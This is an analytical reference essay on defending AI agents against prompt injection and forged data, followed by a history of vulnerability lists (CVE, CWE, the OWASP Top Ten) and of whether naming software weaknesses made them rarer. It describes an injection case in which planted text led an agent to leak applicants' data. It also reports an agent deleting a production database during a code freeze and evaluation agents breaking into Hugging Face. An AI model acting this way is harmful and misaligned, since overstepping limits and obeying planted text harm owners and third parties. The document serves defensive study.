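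| Peters-Gill and colleagues: CaMeL in teams of agents, average of five models | From 12.9% to 0.2%, and to 0.0% with an extended version | On a separate benchmark of professional tasks, CaMeL completed 21.6 percentage points fewer, or 13.4 fewer with the two strongest models |
| Choi and colleagues: strict CaMeL against forged data, with GPT-5.2 | From 49.1% to 0% | Completed tasks fell from 86.5% to 36.5% |

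The security results are very good, at least against the attacks in these benchmarks, but they depend on both hiding untrusted text and checking each action. Without its policy checks, FIDES let 21 attacks through, about as many as a much simpler defence that removes unneeded tools at the start of a task. An agent with the checks but without the hiding completed only 20% of the Slack tasks.

Some of the lost usefulness comes from models that handle placeholders badly, and this part should shrink as models improve. The rest is harder to avoid because some tasks require the agent to see content before it can decide what to do next. Costa and colleagues classified over 40% of the banking and Slack tasks this way. A database never needs to run a customer's name as a command, but an assistant asked to handle the requests in an inbox has to act on instructions in the emails. Even with perfect separation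 of instructions from data, it would still have to work out which requests its owner would approve of.

The experiments with teams of agents show that protecting each agent separately isn't enough. Peters-Gill and colleagues asked a team to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' details on Slack, and planted an instruction in the applicant database. The database agent and the coordinating agent both used CaMeL and kept to their plans. But the coordinator pasted the summary, with the planted instruction, into its request to a third agent. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user and also emailed the details to an outsider. Every message was authentic, so verifying the senders would not have helped. The extended version of CaMeL prevents this by sending instructions and data through separate channels, and it lowered the task completion rate by only about a further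 three percentage points on average.

Forged data is a harder test. When CaMeL's only defense was to keep untrusted text away from the planning model, 25% of the forged-data attacks still succeeded, because they made the quarantined model return false values. Adding the normal data policies lowered the rate only to 23%, partly because a bug lost some of the labels. The strict version stopped every attack, but the agent completed little more than a third of its tasks, so few people are likely to buy it.

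The newest results are more encouraging for coding agents, which work largely by running commands. A command's effects are hard to predict from its text, so *Flowsh* (Kim, Trampert and colleagues, 2026) tracks which files and websites the command actually uses. It holds back changes to files until it has checked them, and blocks network requests that break the policy. None of 19 attack cases succeeded, even when the researchers assumed the attacker fully controlled the model's output after an injection.

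Kim and colleagues also compared Flowsh with a permissive sandbox, an isolated environment with broad access, that required approval whenever it couldn't guarantee safety. Flowsh needed 5.8 times fewer approvals per completed task on office work and 22.5 times fewer on a benchmark of command-line tasks. It also completed fewer tasks, by 7.9 percentage points on office work and 9.7 on the command-line benchmark. Fewer approval requests also improve security if people read each one more carefully. They cite a report by Anthropic that users approve about 93% of its coding agent's requests and pay less attention as the requests accumulate.

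Information-flow control can also prevent some accidents. A confidentiality policy would stop an agent from sending a client's file to the wrong person, whether or not an attacker was involved. But an integrity policy checks only whether the inputs were trustworthy, so an agent that reads only its owner's files and wrongly decides to delete one has not violated it.

### Failures that begin elsewhere

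These defences also assume that the tools are trustworthy. Choi and colleagues state this assumption, which excludes cases like the leaking postmark-mcp package.

Agents also share the flaws of the ordinary software they run on. Shah, in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications (2026)*, gives the example of unsafe deserialization in an agent's memory system. Deserialization turns stored data back into objects that a program can use. If it is done carelessly, specially prepared data can run as code, even before the model processes any input.

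Attackers can also bypass the model with stolen credentials. Shah mentions agents that keep SSH keys, which give access to other computers, in their memory. Someone who obtains such a key can log in directly, and improving the agent's judgement won't stop them. A key that expires after an hour would at least limit the damage.

People can make mistakes without an attacker's help, as when a finance worker approves a payment because the agent confidently misread an invoice. An attacker can make such mistakes more likely. In the fake code review demonstration, the coding agents asked for approval before accepting the change, but their explanation to the user relied on the forged record. A developer could have caught the problem by checking the code separately, though the agent was supposed to save them that work.

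In other cases the agent itself does the harm. The security company Cycode notes that in July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a production database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the software. The incident falls under rogue agents, a category that Sotiropoulos and colleagues associate with "misalignment, concealment, and self-directed action". Separating instructions from data would not have helped, because the agent was disregarding its owner's wishes, not obeying someone else's. Tighter permissions would have helped, because the freeze evidently left the agent able to delete the database and relied on it to comply.

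In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Because the agents were the attackers, a defence that protects agents from outsiders would not have addressed the threat. Firmer limits on what the agents could reach from the evaluation were the more relevant safeguard. The registry by Kumar and colleagues includes 92 failures without an adversary, which suggest that harm can also begin without an outside attacker in many less dramatic ways.

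### An intervention test for the ten categories

One way to judge how much the categories share is to imagine two ideal repairs and ask which threats would remain. The table below is this reference's own analysis. *Perfect separation* means the model never obeys text from anyone except its developer and its user, though it may still use other text as information. *Tight permissions* means the agent has only the access its current task needs, and only while the task needs it.

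| Category | Would perfect separation remove it? | Would tight permissions limit it? | What would remain? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ASI01 Goal hijack | Almost entirely | Yes | Forged information that leads the agent to the wrong action |
| ASI02 Tool misuse | Only where planted instructions cause it | Yes | Mistakes and ambiguous requests, within the access the task needs |
| ASI03 Identity and privilege abuse | Only where text persuades the agent to misuse its authority | Yes, more than any other category | Stolen credentials, until they expire |
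| ASI04 Supply chain | Only where a component attacks through its text | Yes | Malicious code that abuses access it needs for its job |
| ASI05 Unexpected code execution | Only where planted instructions cause it | Yes, if the limits on the code hold | Ordinary software flaws and harmful code written by mistake |
| ASI06 Memory and context poisoning | Stored instructions, but not stored falsehoods | Partly | False information that the agent believes later |
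| ASI07 Inter-agent communication | Only where a genuine message carries planted text | Partly | Impersonation of an agent that has a right to give orders |
| ASI08 Cascading failures | Only where planted instructions start them | Yes | Honest errors that other agents accept and act on |
| ASI09 Human–agent trust | Only where planted instructions turn the agent against its user | Very little, because a person takes the final step | Convincing mistakes and careless approval |
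| ASI10 Rogue agents | Only where an attacker hijacks the agent | Yes | Harmful choices by the agent, within the access it needs |

Perfect separation would nearly eliminate one category and remove part of each of the others, though a large part of several would remain. This affects all ten categories, while OWASP maps prompt injection to six, because the table counts even small contributions.

Some of the entries are debatable. An agent that takes orders from other agents has to treat some of their messages as instructions, so perfect separation can't protect it from a convincing impostor. If we assume instead that the system always knows who wrote each piece of text, impersonation and much of the forged data disappear from the last column. But that assumption is much stronger, and it includes the authentication that ASI07 calls for.

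Tight permissions would at least partly limit nine of the ten categories, but would eliminate none. Consistent with this, Shah's summary recommends restricted access or some form of isolation for at least seven categories. Shah also describes OWASP's principle of "least agency", which gives an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, limited tasks.

The failures in the table have about six causes:

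- text whose origin the agent can't establish
- malicious components
- ordinary flaws in the surrounding software, including weak limits on code
- stolen or forged identities
- the agent's own mistakes and harmful choices
- people's misplaced trust

Grouping the categories by their fixes gave the same number, but the causes are slightly different. They leave out excessive permissions, which do no harm until something misuses them, and include the agent's own choices. Someone who sees malicious components and accidental flaws as one problem of bad code would count five causes.

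The claim that there is one failure is largely right for attacks through content. Attacks through emails, web pages, stored memories and tool outputs all exploit a model's inability to reliably judge where its text came from. The claim has to be worded this broadly to cover forged data.

The claim is wrong about attacks in general, because a leaking package or a stolen key can do harm while the model behaves perfectly. It is even less accurate about all failures, since an agent can delete a database without being attacked.

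Excess authority may look like a better candidate for the single failure, but it doesn't account for every case, because the authority a task needs is often enough to cause trouble. An assistant that replies to clients must be able to read their messages and write to them, so it could send one client's documents to another even with the tightest permissions that let it do its job. Limiting what an agent can do does help with almost every category, though this is partly true by definition, since an agent that can't do anything can't do any harm.

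## What happened when earlier software lists became requirements?

By 1999, researchers had spent more than twenty years trying to assign each software flaw to a single class. MITRE, the American nonprofit behind ATLAS, had a more immediate problem because it protected its own network with security tools from several vendors and couldn't easily tell when two tools were reporting the same flaw.

### Names before classes

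Mann and Christey (1999), in *Towards a Common Enumeration of Vulnerabilities*, describe a flaw in NFS, a system for sharing files over a network. One vendor's database called it "nfs-guess", another vendor's tool called it "NFS file handle guessing check", and an official advisory covered it, along with other flaws, under the title "SunOS NFS Jumbo and fsirand Patches". Someone had to read all the descriptions to discover that they covered the same flaw. The number of NFS flaws was also unclear. One tool had 13 tests for them, while searches of two other databases returned 20 and 4 entries.

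Another flaw had ten names, according to Route Fifty's *Mitre publishes a dictionary of security threats* (2000). Administrators couldn't apply a fix if they weren't sure which problem they had.

Mann and Christey proposed the public list that became CVE. It would give each vulnerability only a unique name and a short description. They deliberately left out classes because every extra field would give people something else to disagree about. Even in their own database, they had already given up on recording precisely which operating systems each flaw affected. A scanner's maker describes a flaw by the test that finds it, while a researcher may describe it by the programmer's mistake. A shared name lets both keep their own descriptions and still know that they mean the same flaw.

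A shared list also saves work. Linking ten databases directly to one another takes 45 mappings, one for each pair, but linking each to CVE takes only ten. Mann and Christey compared their field to chemistry before the periodic table. Lavoisier and colleagues listed 33 elements in 1787, more than 80 years before Mendeleev found a good way to arrange them.

Under the proposal, someone still has to decide whether two closely related faults are one vulnerability or two. Mann and Christey suggested following the level of detail that most existing tools used. A bare list is also awkward to browse. In an October 1999 mailing-list exchange, *The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures taxonomy*, Aylward (1999) quotes Ted Doty of the security company ISS complaining that users wanted to sort flaws, for instance to see all the high-risk ones in file-transfer software, and CVE gave them no way to do it.

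### A catalogue with several arrangements

MITRE later turned to types of weakness, and in 2005 it published a preliminary list that led to CWE. CWE has entries at many levels of generality rather than a single set of classes. SQL injection, for example, comes under a broader entry for injection, which comes under a still broader one for failing to neutralise special characters.

CWE also has several *views*, which arrange the same entries for different purposes. One groups them by topics familiar to programmers, and another by how the weaknesses relate to one another. A weakness therefore has a permanent number but no single place in the classification, which is close to what Bishop had come to accept by 1999.

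CWE doesn't guarantee that people will label a flaw consistently. OWASP's *The Ten Most Critical Web Application Security Risks* (2025) points out that several CWE entries can fit the same common problem, such as injection or a hardcoded password, and that testers may choose different ones. In 2017, after more than a decade of work on the catalogue, some of the biggest weaknesses still had no CWE entry, according to Andrew van der Stock, who took over OWASP's web list that year. But CWE does give the makers of shorter lists something to count and group.

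### Eight editions of the web Top Ten

OWASP's original Top Ten, on web applications, came out in 2003, and the 2025 edition is the eighth. Its categories have changed a good deal:

| Subject | How OWASP has categorised it |
| --- | --- |
| Access control | One category at first. In 2007 OWASP split it in two, to draw attention to both access to data and access to functions, and in 2017 it merged them again. |
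| Server-side request forgery (tricking a server into sending requests for an attacker) | A category of its own in 2021, part of access control in 2025 |
| Cross-site scripting (planting code that runs in other visitors' browsers) | A category of its own until 2017, part of injection since 2021 |
| Exposed data | "Sensitive data exposure" in 2013 and 2017, "cryptographic failures" since 2021 |
| Outside components | Components with known vulnerabilities from 2013, widened to "software supply chain failures" in 2025 |

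Reasonable people can disagree about which threats belong in the same category, as they did with cross-site scripting. When OWASP (2017) announced that year's final list, van der Stock defended keeping cross-site scripting separate from injection, although it is technically a kind of injection. He thought it would swamp the discussion of the other kinds, and the fixes are very different. A parameterised query protects a database but not a web page, where the site has to encode a visitor's text so that browsers display it instead of running it. Four years later, OWASP merged the two categories. It faces a similar choice about whether to merge goal hijack and memory poisoning in the agentic list.

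Merging categories makes room for new ones without removing old ones. NVISO's *OWASP Top 10 2025* (2026), a review by a security company, counts 12 categories added since the list began and only 7 removed. Half of the current categories cover more than 30 CWE entries each. A broad category is less likely to omit something important, but it's also less useful to a programmer deciding what to do.

OWASP has also tried to name causes instead of symptoms. Exposed data is a symptom, and people can't work out what to fix just from knowing that it happened. "Cryptographic failures" names a cause, but it's narrower, because data can leak for reasons unrelated to encryption. OWASP says it is "basically impossible" to create ten categories with no overlap.

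Jeff Williams, who created the Top Ten, has called the first edition "just anecdotal". For the 2025 edition OWASP had test results from more than 2.8 million applications, and its method had several steps:

- For each weakness, OWASP worked out the share of tested applications that had it at least once. It ignored repeats, because an automated tool may report the same mistake 4,000 times where a human tester lists it once.
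- It added average scores for how easy each weakness is to exploit and how much damage it does, which it took from CVE records.
- It grouped the weaknesses, ranked 12 candidate categories on this data, and let a survey of practitioners promote two of them.

The survey is included because test results describe the past and omit anything testers can't yet check for. Supply chain failures, for example, appeared least often of any category in the data, but respondents overwhelmingly voted them a top concern. Reserving two places for the survey's choices makes it easier to see where opinion took precedence over the data than it is with the blended score in the 2026 LLM list.

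Judgment also affects the other eight places on the list. OWASP spent several months grouping the weaknesses for 2025 and says it could have spent longer. In 2017 the project's leaders rated the risks in a meeting of about five hours. They had good data on how common each risk was and used their own best estimates for the other factors.

### The 2017 draft and the "failure to buy a tool"

A dispute led OWASP to use a survey to fill two places on its list. In April 2017 it published a draft with two new categories. The more controversial was A7, "Insufficient Attack Protection". Williams and Wichers (2017), in *OWASP Top 10*, wrote that most applications lacked the basic ability to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. The other new category was A10, "Underprotected APIs", which covered the interfaces programs use to communicate.

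Williams was also a founder and the chief technology officer of Contrast Security, which sold *runtime application self-protection*, software that works inside an application to detect and block attacks. Contrast had supplied one of the 11 large datasets behind the draft. According to Johansson's *OWASP Top 10 2017* (2018), a set of slides based on van der Stock's material, critics said the new categories amounted to "failure to buy a tool". Some people on Twitter accused those responsible of corruption and nepotism, CyberScoop reported in *OWASP postpones publication of Top 10 app vulnerabilities draft* (2017).

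Waratek, a competitor of Contrast, also objected to A7, asking OWASP to remove it because the lack of a product or process isn't a vulnerability in the usual sense. This objection carries some weight because Waratek could have profited from A7.

Jeff Williams (2017), in *Adding "A7: Insufficient Attack Protection" to the OWASP Top 10*, replied that Contrast benefited far more from the older categories, such as SQL injection, and that free tools could also detect attacks. He pointed out that OWASP had previously added categories that the industry hadn't yet taken seriously. An independent defence, *OWASP Top 10 A7 Thoughts* (2017), noted that almost every application already has some protection of this kind, because it locks an account after too many wrong passwords. The employee in charge of projects at OWASP wrote in May 2017 that he had seen no violation of OWASP's rules, that the call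 for data had been open, and that the data were public.

These replies are fairly good on the narrow question of whether A7 required anyone to buy something, but they don't address the conflict of interest. Even if Williams was entirely sincere, he was helping to decide whether a lack of protection against attacks belonged on the industry's best-known list of risks while his company sold such protection. Scanners and bug-bounty services (which pay people for reporting flaws) used the list to classify their findings, as TechBeacon pointed out at the time, so a new category could affect many products.

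Williams and Wichers handed the project over to van der Stock in late May, and he brought in co-leaders. Participants at a meeting in June agreed that the project would always have at least two unrelated leaders, that the community would choose up to two forward-looking items, and that anyone could trace the list back to the data. Van der Stock, Smithline and colleagues (2017) added that developers must be able to address every item without paid tools or services.

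The new team collected more data, eventually covering over 114,000 applications, and received more than 500 survey responses. The final list in November left out both disputed categories. The survey decided two places on the list, which went to insecure deserialization and "Insufficient Logging and Monitoring".

But insufficient logging is also a missing defence, and it concerns much the same problem as A7, that companies don't notice attacks. OWASP admitted that many people considered it a missing control rather than a weakness. It may have been easier to accept because hundreds of people had answered a survey, and because a company can start by asking its own staff whether they noticed a test attack. This suggests that the process and the suspected sales motive mattered more than any principle about what counts as a vulnerability.

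### How an awareness list becomes a rule

Van der Stock put a notice at the front of the 2007 edition of the OWASP Top 10 asking people not to use it as a standard. The list still "got adopted as the standard", he says in Pivot Point Security's *You Should Probably Rethink How You're Using the OWASP Top 10* (2020), because ten items looked manageable and people thought they needed to do nothing else.

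Williams and Wichers noted that by 2017 PCI DSS, the security standard for companies that handle payment cards, referred to the list, as did the US Federal Trade Commission and a defence agency. Referring to ten well-known problems let the card industry set a minimum requirement for web applications without writing the technical details itself.

Other organisations have used the list in audits. In a guide, NHS Digital, which ran technology for England's health service, called the list a good starting point for protecting web applications and told staff to work with their website developers "to assure compliance". The Secure Controls Framework's *Set Theory Relationship Mapping (STRM) OWASP Top 10* (March 2026) matched the newest edition to a catalogue of compliance controls.

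OWASP says that its Top Ten is primarily for awareness and is the "bare minimum" as a coding or testing standard. Some of the categories are hard to test. A tester who attacks a website from outside may find a weakness caused by a bad design decision, but can't establish that the design is sound. OWASP instead recommends its Application Security Verification Standard (ASVS), whose requirements testers can check. It also discourages vendors from claiming that a tool covers the whole Top Ten, because that is "simply untrue". NVISO goes further and says that customers are ill-advised to ask for a test "according to the Top 10", and that security companies are just as ill-advised to offer one.

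Another list was meant from the beginning partly to influence purchasing. In January 2009 MITRE and the SANS Institute, a security training company, published the CWE/SANS Top 25 Most Dangerous Programming Errors, with support from the National Security Agency and the Department of Homeland Security. The organisers wanted buyers to write it into contracts. According to Route Fifty's *List creates software security squabble*, SANS announced that the list would "change the way organizations buy software, right away". In an endorsement published by MITRE (2009), Chris Wysopal of the security company Veracode called the 25 errors a minimum set that developers must remove before customers use their software. SANS had something to gain because it sold courses on writing secure code (WeLiveSecurity, 2009).

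### The case against top-N lists

Gary McGraw, chief technology officer of the software-security consultancy Cigital, responded within days in InformIT's *Top 11 Reasons Why Top 10 (or Top 25) Lists Don't Work*. McGraw granted that such lists get programmers thinking about attackers and that almost any attention to the subject was welcome. Of the eleven reasons, these seem the strongest:

- **Organisations differ.** Their programmers have different habits and use different technologies, so a company would be lucky if its own worst bugs matched a generic list.
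- **Lists neglect design.** McGraw estimated that about half of all security defects are flaws in the design, while the lists mostly contain bugs in the code.
- **They help auditors more than developers.** Someone who knows what not to do may still not know how to build the thing properly.
- **They mix levels.** A buffer overflow is a specific coding mistake, whereas failing to protect network traffic is a much more general problem.
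- **They produce misleading metrics.** A company can reduce its count of listed bugs without becoming much safer.

Some of the other objections are weaker. "Ten is not enough", for instance, is true of every short list, and the people who make them know it. Route Fifty's columnist compared such a list to a rail fence, where removing the top rail only exposes the next one, but thought attackers would at least have to move on to flaws that were harder to exploit.

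Steven Christey, co-author of the CVE proposal, edited the Top 25. In March 2009, McGraw and colleagues released BSIMM, a model of what companies actually do about software security, and announced that the time for science had come. In a post titled *BSIMM* on the secure coding mailing list, Christey (2009) asked why the model recommended a "top N bugs list" when McGraw was such a critic of lists.

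McGraw answered that this was a list for one organisation. A company could scan its code, find its most common bug, train its programmers to avoid it and then start on the next. But he called it "insane" to use a generic list to decide what software to buy. Christey largely accepted the distinction, and said his recent talk had described the Top 25 as incomplete and not necessarily relevant to every organisation. He also asked whether the developers' private lists matched what their customers cared about, and McGraw couldn't recall a case where customers had driven the choice.

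McGraw's alternative also had a weakness. Manico (2009), in *BSIMM*, replied that a scanner's list includes only what that vendor's scanner can find. OWASP later gave much the same reason for its survey. A company that relied only on its scanner might never find a design flaw, and missing design flaws was one of McGraw's main complaints about public lists.

Kenneth van Wyk, who had contributed to the Top 25, worried about how people would use it. Security auditors had already turned an earlier SANS list into a checklist. Van Wyk called this "negative validation", which means checking something for known faults and assuming it's safe if none turn up. A reviewer checking for 25 errors might pass a program with an error that isn't on the list. In positive validation, the reviewer decides in advance what good software must do and treats anything that doesn't conform as dangerous. Van Wyk still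 wanted every developer to learn the list, as a way to interest them in principles like least privilege.

### Which objections held up?

Van Wyk's warning held up best. OWASP has had to keep repeating much the same warning about its own list since 2007, which suggests that a disclaimer has little effect on people who want a short requirement.

MITRE soon acted on two of McGraw's complaints. According to a participant's account, CERIAS's *Making the CWE Top 25, 2010 Edition* (2010), the second edition had entries at more consistent levels of detail and several *profiles*, which ranked the weaknesses differently for different users. Contributors also voted on how common and how important each weakness was, whereas in 2009 individual "champions" had argued for entries. The first edition had shown why profiles were needed. Weaknesses that let attackers exhaust a system's resources narrowly missed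 that list, in 26th place, partly because voters cared less about keeping systems running than about protecting data, and an online shop might well have the opposite priorities.

McGraw was also right about design, and OWASP added "Insecure Design" to the Top Ten in 2021. NVISO classifies half of the current list as design and configuration problems, so a list can cover design. Adding it made the Top Ten a better description of what goes wrong but a worse basis for an audit, because an outside tester can't check for most design mistakes.

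The prediction that lists would quickly become obsolete was less accurate. Failures of encryption have appeared in every edition of the web Top Ten, and injection was still fifth in 2025. Part of this stability comes from the categories growing broader, so that they can cover new attacks without a change of name. But what people could learn about injection and access control from the 2003 list still matters.

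### What carries over to agents

Buyers and auditors will probably treat the Agentic Top 10 as a requirement, as they did with the web list, even if OWASP calls it a starting point. A contract that demands "protection against goal hijack" would be nearly impossible to enforce, because nobody can show that a model will resist every planted instruction. But a tester could check in an afternoon whether a system meets a specific requirement such as "The assistant can't email anyone outside the company without a person's approval." Certifying that a system is free of rogue agents will be even harder than certifying that it is free of insecure design, because an agent that behaves well throughout a test may still make a harmful choice later.

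OWASP could also apply the 2017 reforms to the agentic list, which has no published selection rule and relies heavily on people from security vendors. It could make the data public, state the survey's role and promise that small teams can address each item without buying a product. Each of these steps would make a repeat of the A7 dispute less likely.

Giving each incident a neutral identifier before classifying it would also help, since CVE does not cover events like the Replit deletion. Researchers could then disagree about an incident's category and still be sure they were discussing the same event.

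The comparison is less useful for judging the quality of the current categories. The Agentic Top 10 is only a year old, and OWASP didn't publish all the data behind a draft of the web list until 14 years after that list began. It would be fairer to compare the first agentic list with the 2003 web list, which was based on anecdotes but turned out to be a reasonable start. Agents are also changing faster than websites did. OWASP revises the web list every three or four years, while the LLM Top 10 is already in its third edition since 2023, so a contract that cites a category should at least name the edition.

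The most important difference may be that the agent list has no settled catalogue of weaknesses behind it. The ten categories in OWASP's 2025 web list group 248 CWE entries. When OWASP moved cross-site scripting into injection, a company that had recorded its cases under CWE-79 could keep counting them the same way. CWE has begun to cover AI, but it's hard to say which of its entries would make up "rogue agents" or "cascading failures". A team that files its incidents only under ASI06, the category for memory poisoning, may have to reread them all if OWASP merges that category into goal hijack.

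## Did naming a software weakness make it rarer?

CWE numbers are permanent, so people can track a named weakness over many years and see whether it became less common. It is much harder to tell whether naming it, or putting it on a well-known list, contributed to any decline.

An experiment would be the best evidence. A large company could give half its teams a list and training based on it, leave the other half alone, and have the same testers examine both groups' new code a year later. If only the listed flaws were rarer in the trained teams' code, the list probably directed people's attention without making them better programmers overall. There doesn't seem to be a published study of this kind.

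Researchers could run an easier test with MITRE's own data. MITRE's *News & Events* (2026) announces an "On the Cusp" list of the weaknesses in places 26 to 40, just below its Top 25. Weaknesses in 25th and 26th place are about equally common and severe, but only the 25th gets the Top 25's publicity. If that publicity makes weaknesses rarer, those just inside the Top 25 should decline faster than those just outside it. Researchers would need several years of lists, since small changes in the data can swap two neighbours.

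### Why trends aren't enough

Most of the available evidence consists of trends in vulnerability records, which can change for reasons unrelated to how well people program. One reason is growth in the number of records. A study of 2019 used 17,308, while the latest Top 25 used 39,080 from a single year. A weakness could therefore become rarer in each program and still appear in more records.

The records also under-represent weaknesses that tools struggle to find. By contrast, fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of malformed inputs, is very good at exposing memory errors, according to MITRE's *Supplemental Details* (2022). The records leave out most flaws in online services and in software that a company writes for its own use. At least 2,507 records from 2020 and 2021 were too vague for anyone to identify the weakness.

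Changed definitions can also have a large effect on the counts, even when the software is the same. Until 2025, MITRE converted every label to one of about 130 standard weaknesses, so a specific weakness often counted towards a broader one. According to MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Key Insights* (2025), "improper privilege management" had 219 records after this stopped and dropped off the list. Under the old rule, it would have had 633 and would probably have stayed.

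Ranks are even less informative than counts, because the Top 25 would stay the same if programmers halved the number of every kind of flaw.

### SQL injection

SQL injection happens when a program builds a database query by joining its own text to a visitor's, which lets the visitor add commands. Jeff Forristal described the attack in the hacker magazine *Phrack* in 1998, and the name came into use soon afterwards. Java programmers had been able to prevent it with parameterised queries since 1997, so the name gave programmers a reason to use an existing fix.

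More than 25 years later, MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 25 Most Dangerous Software Weaknesses* (2025) ranks SQL injection second. The number of SQL injection records rose by almost 1,000 in a year. Much of that rise may come from better labelling and growth in records overall, so it doesn't show that programmers are getting worse. But the ranking and the rise are hard to reconcile with the idea that a famous name and a well-known remedy are enough to make a weakness rarer.

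A programmer can still join a visitor's text to a database command and get a query that passes every ordinary test. A training course doesn't change this. Google changed the interface instead. Its internal database functions accept only a special type of value, not ordinary text, and programmers can build that value only from text in the program itself or from other trusted sources. Programmers can't accidentally add a visitor's text to a command, and SQL injection has practically disappeared from Google's own code.

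The name was probably most useful here because it refers to one mistake with one standard remedy, so a company can turn it into a rule that software enforces.

### Cross-site scripting

In cross-site scripting, a website includes a visitor's text in a page without making it harmless. If a comment on a shop's website contains a script, other customers' browsers will run it with those customers' privileges, and the attacker can take over their sessions. Engineers at Microsoft introduced the name in early 2000. It describes an early form of the attack, in which one site used another, and a programmer can learn little from it about what to fix. CWE's formal name, "Improper Neutralization of Input During Web Page Generation", is harder to remember but identifies the mistake.

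The basic remedy is escaping, which replaces characters such as angle brackets with codes so that the browser displays them as text. Escaping is hard to apply consistently because the rules differ for ordinary text, web addresses and scripts, and a large application inserts text in hundreds of places. *Securing the Tangled Web*, an article on Google's approach, calls these flaws "deceptively simple in cause and remedy" but surprisingly hard to prevent in large projects. Templates with automatic escaping detect the context and apply the right rule, so the programmer doesn't have to remember it.

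Some scripts get into a page later, when code already running in the browser inserts text. In *If It's Not Secure, It Should Not Compile*, Wang, Bangert and Kern describe how Google hardened the functions that do this. They note that, over decades, inspection and testing alone had not reliably eliminated cross-site scripting from complex applications. As with database queries, the functions now accept only safe types of value, and a program that passes any other type doesn't compile.

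According to Google's own figures, a single large application such as Gmail typically had tens of these flaws a year in the early 2010s. By 2024, all the applications built on the company's protected frameworks together had a low single-digit number. Google says about a dozen full-time security engineers maintain the libraries and review critical code for more than ten thousand developers. The figures cover only applications built on those frameworks, and some of the remaining risk comes from older components that haven't moved to the new system. Ordinary changes in reporting probably don't explain such a large fall, especially since outsiders can earn rewards for finding such flaws.

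Cross-site scripting has been first on the Top 25 for two years running, and the number of records for it rose by more than 3,000 in the latest data. This is weaker evidence that naming it failed than it looks. CVE records mostly exclude online services and better reflect software that people install themselves, so the Top 25 would barely change even if every large website did what Google did.

The name was probably most useful to Google as a way to count reports of the weakness. Without years of reports under one heading, it would have been harder to see that training and code review helped but didn't solve the problem.

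### Memory safety

The attack on fingerd, in which an overlong name overwrote a return address, exploited one of a family of memory errors. Another is *use after free*, in which a program releases a block of memory and later uses it again, although something else may now be stored there. A programmer can cause this while fixing a different problem, by releasing an object that a distant part of the program still uses.

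A US Air Force study had described buffer overflows by 1972, and the fingerd attack made them famous in 1988. The broader term "memory safety" describes both what all these programs lack and the remedy, which is a language that prevents the errors. Java and Go reclaim memory automatically once nothing refers to it. Rust's compiler checks how long each reference may be used, so Rust doesn't need automatic reclamation, which makes it practical for operating systems.

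Android has the best measurements. Google (2024) reports that memory errors fell from 76% of Android's vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24% in 2024, compared with an industry norm of about 70%. The number of memory errors also fell, and other vulnerabilities would have had to increase tenfold to cause the drop in share on their own. The 2024 number is a projection of 36 for the full year, based on 27 by September. Google had also been making its existing unsafe code safer, so the new languages may not account for the whole decline.

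The share has since fallen below 20%, according to *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025). Vander Stoep also reports that Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's 5 million or so lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for C and C++ is about 1,000 per million.

The one potential vulnerability in the Rust code was an overflow in an image decoder. Google fixed it before release, and Android's memory allocator would have made it impossible to exploit anyway. One case isn't much to base a rate on, and people have had far longer to search the older code. But even with four more such flaws, the Rust code would have one per million lines, a thousand times fewer than C and C++. The comparison isn't limited to easy code, and about 4% of the Rust code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where programmers can bypass some of the checks.

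Rust has advantages that might persuade even a manager who had never heard of the Top 25 to switch. Changes written in Rust spend about 25% less time in review than changes in C++, and Google has to undo medium and large ones only about a quarter as often. Many of the same people write both languages, so the differences probably aren't just because better programmers choose Rust.

Unlike the separate names, the umbrella name gave people a reason to change the programming language, because it grouped overflows and use after free as weaknesses that both depend on the language. They could then measure the whole family together. Someone who works on use after free alone may look for a better detection tool instead.

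### The same names, with different results

Google's programmers and everyone else had the same names and could read the same lists. Names alone therefore can't explain why these weaknesses became so much rarer at Google. The wider industry's ranks show no comparable decline:

| Weakness | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cross-site scripting | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| SQL injection | 6 | 3 | 2 |
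| Out-of-bounds write | 12 | 1 | 5 |
| Use after free | 7 | 4 | 7 |
| Out-of-bounds read | 5 | 7 | 8 |
| Memory buffer errors in general (CWE-119) | 1 | 17 | Not listed |

The fall to 17th place in the last row probably happened only because analysts started to use more precise labels. Out-of-bounds write, a more specific name for some of the same errors, rose from 12th to first over the same period. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) nevertheless treats the fall as a small but encouraging sign. Out-of-bounds write's fall to fifth in 2025 is also hard to interpret, because three kinds of buffer overflow entered the list under their own names that year.

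MITRE counted 15 weaknesses that appeared on every list from 2019 to 2023 "despite ongoing visibility to the community". It called for more focused training and better choices of design and tools. Training has some use, and CERIAS reports that contributors to the 2010 Top 25 produced an educational ranking that gave extra weight to hard-to-explain concepts and covered older weaknesses so that solved problems wouldn't return. But Google's experience suggests that training reaches a limit when programmers have to get hundreds of small decisions right. McGraw's 2009 InformIT column against top-N lists had already recommended automated tools and, better still, "adopting programming languages that don't suck".

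Attackers also still exploit old weaknesses. Lagonsin (2026), in *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits*, reports that the US cybersecurity agency CISA reviewed two years of data on vulnerabilities known to have been exploited. It found that 41.5% belonged to categories that people had called "unforgivable" nearly two decades earlier because they were well understood and easy to avoid, such as command injection and hard-coded passwords. Naming these weaknesses clearly didn't eliminate them, though we can't tell from this how many more there would have been without the names.

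Google had unusual advantages. It keeps most of its code in one place, can require thousands of developers to use the same libraries, and has the money to build them. A small company can't do this, but it can choose a web framework that escapes text automatically or write new programs in a memory-safe language. In old software that nobody is paid to rewrite, naming a weakness may do little more than describe it.

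### How MITRE scores the Top 25

Companies that follow the Top 25 also depend on its formula. Apart from some rescaling, a weakness's score is its number of records multiplied by their average severity. Severity comes from CVSS, a standard 0-to-10 scoring system based on how easy a flaw is to exploit and how much damage it does.

MITRE's formula seems to treat frequency and severity equally. *Measurements of the Most Significant Software Security Weaknesses* (Galhardo, Mell and colleagues, 2020) found that severity hardly mattered in practice. Three of the four researchers worked at the US standards agency NIST. In several versions of the calculation, the scores correlated at 0.97 to 0.99 with frequency but only 0.08 to 0.25 with severity. A top 20 made with MITRE's formula contained exactly the 20 most frequent weaknesses and only one of the ten most severe.

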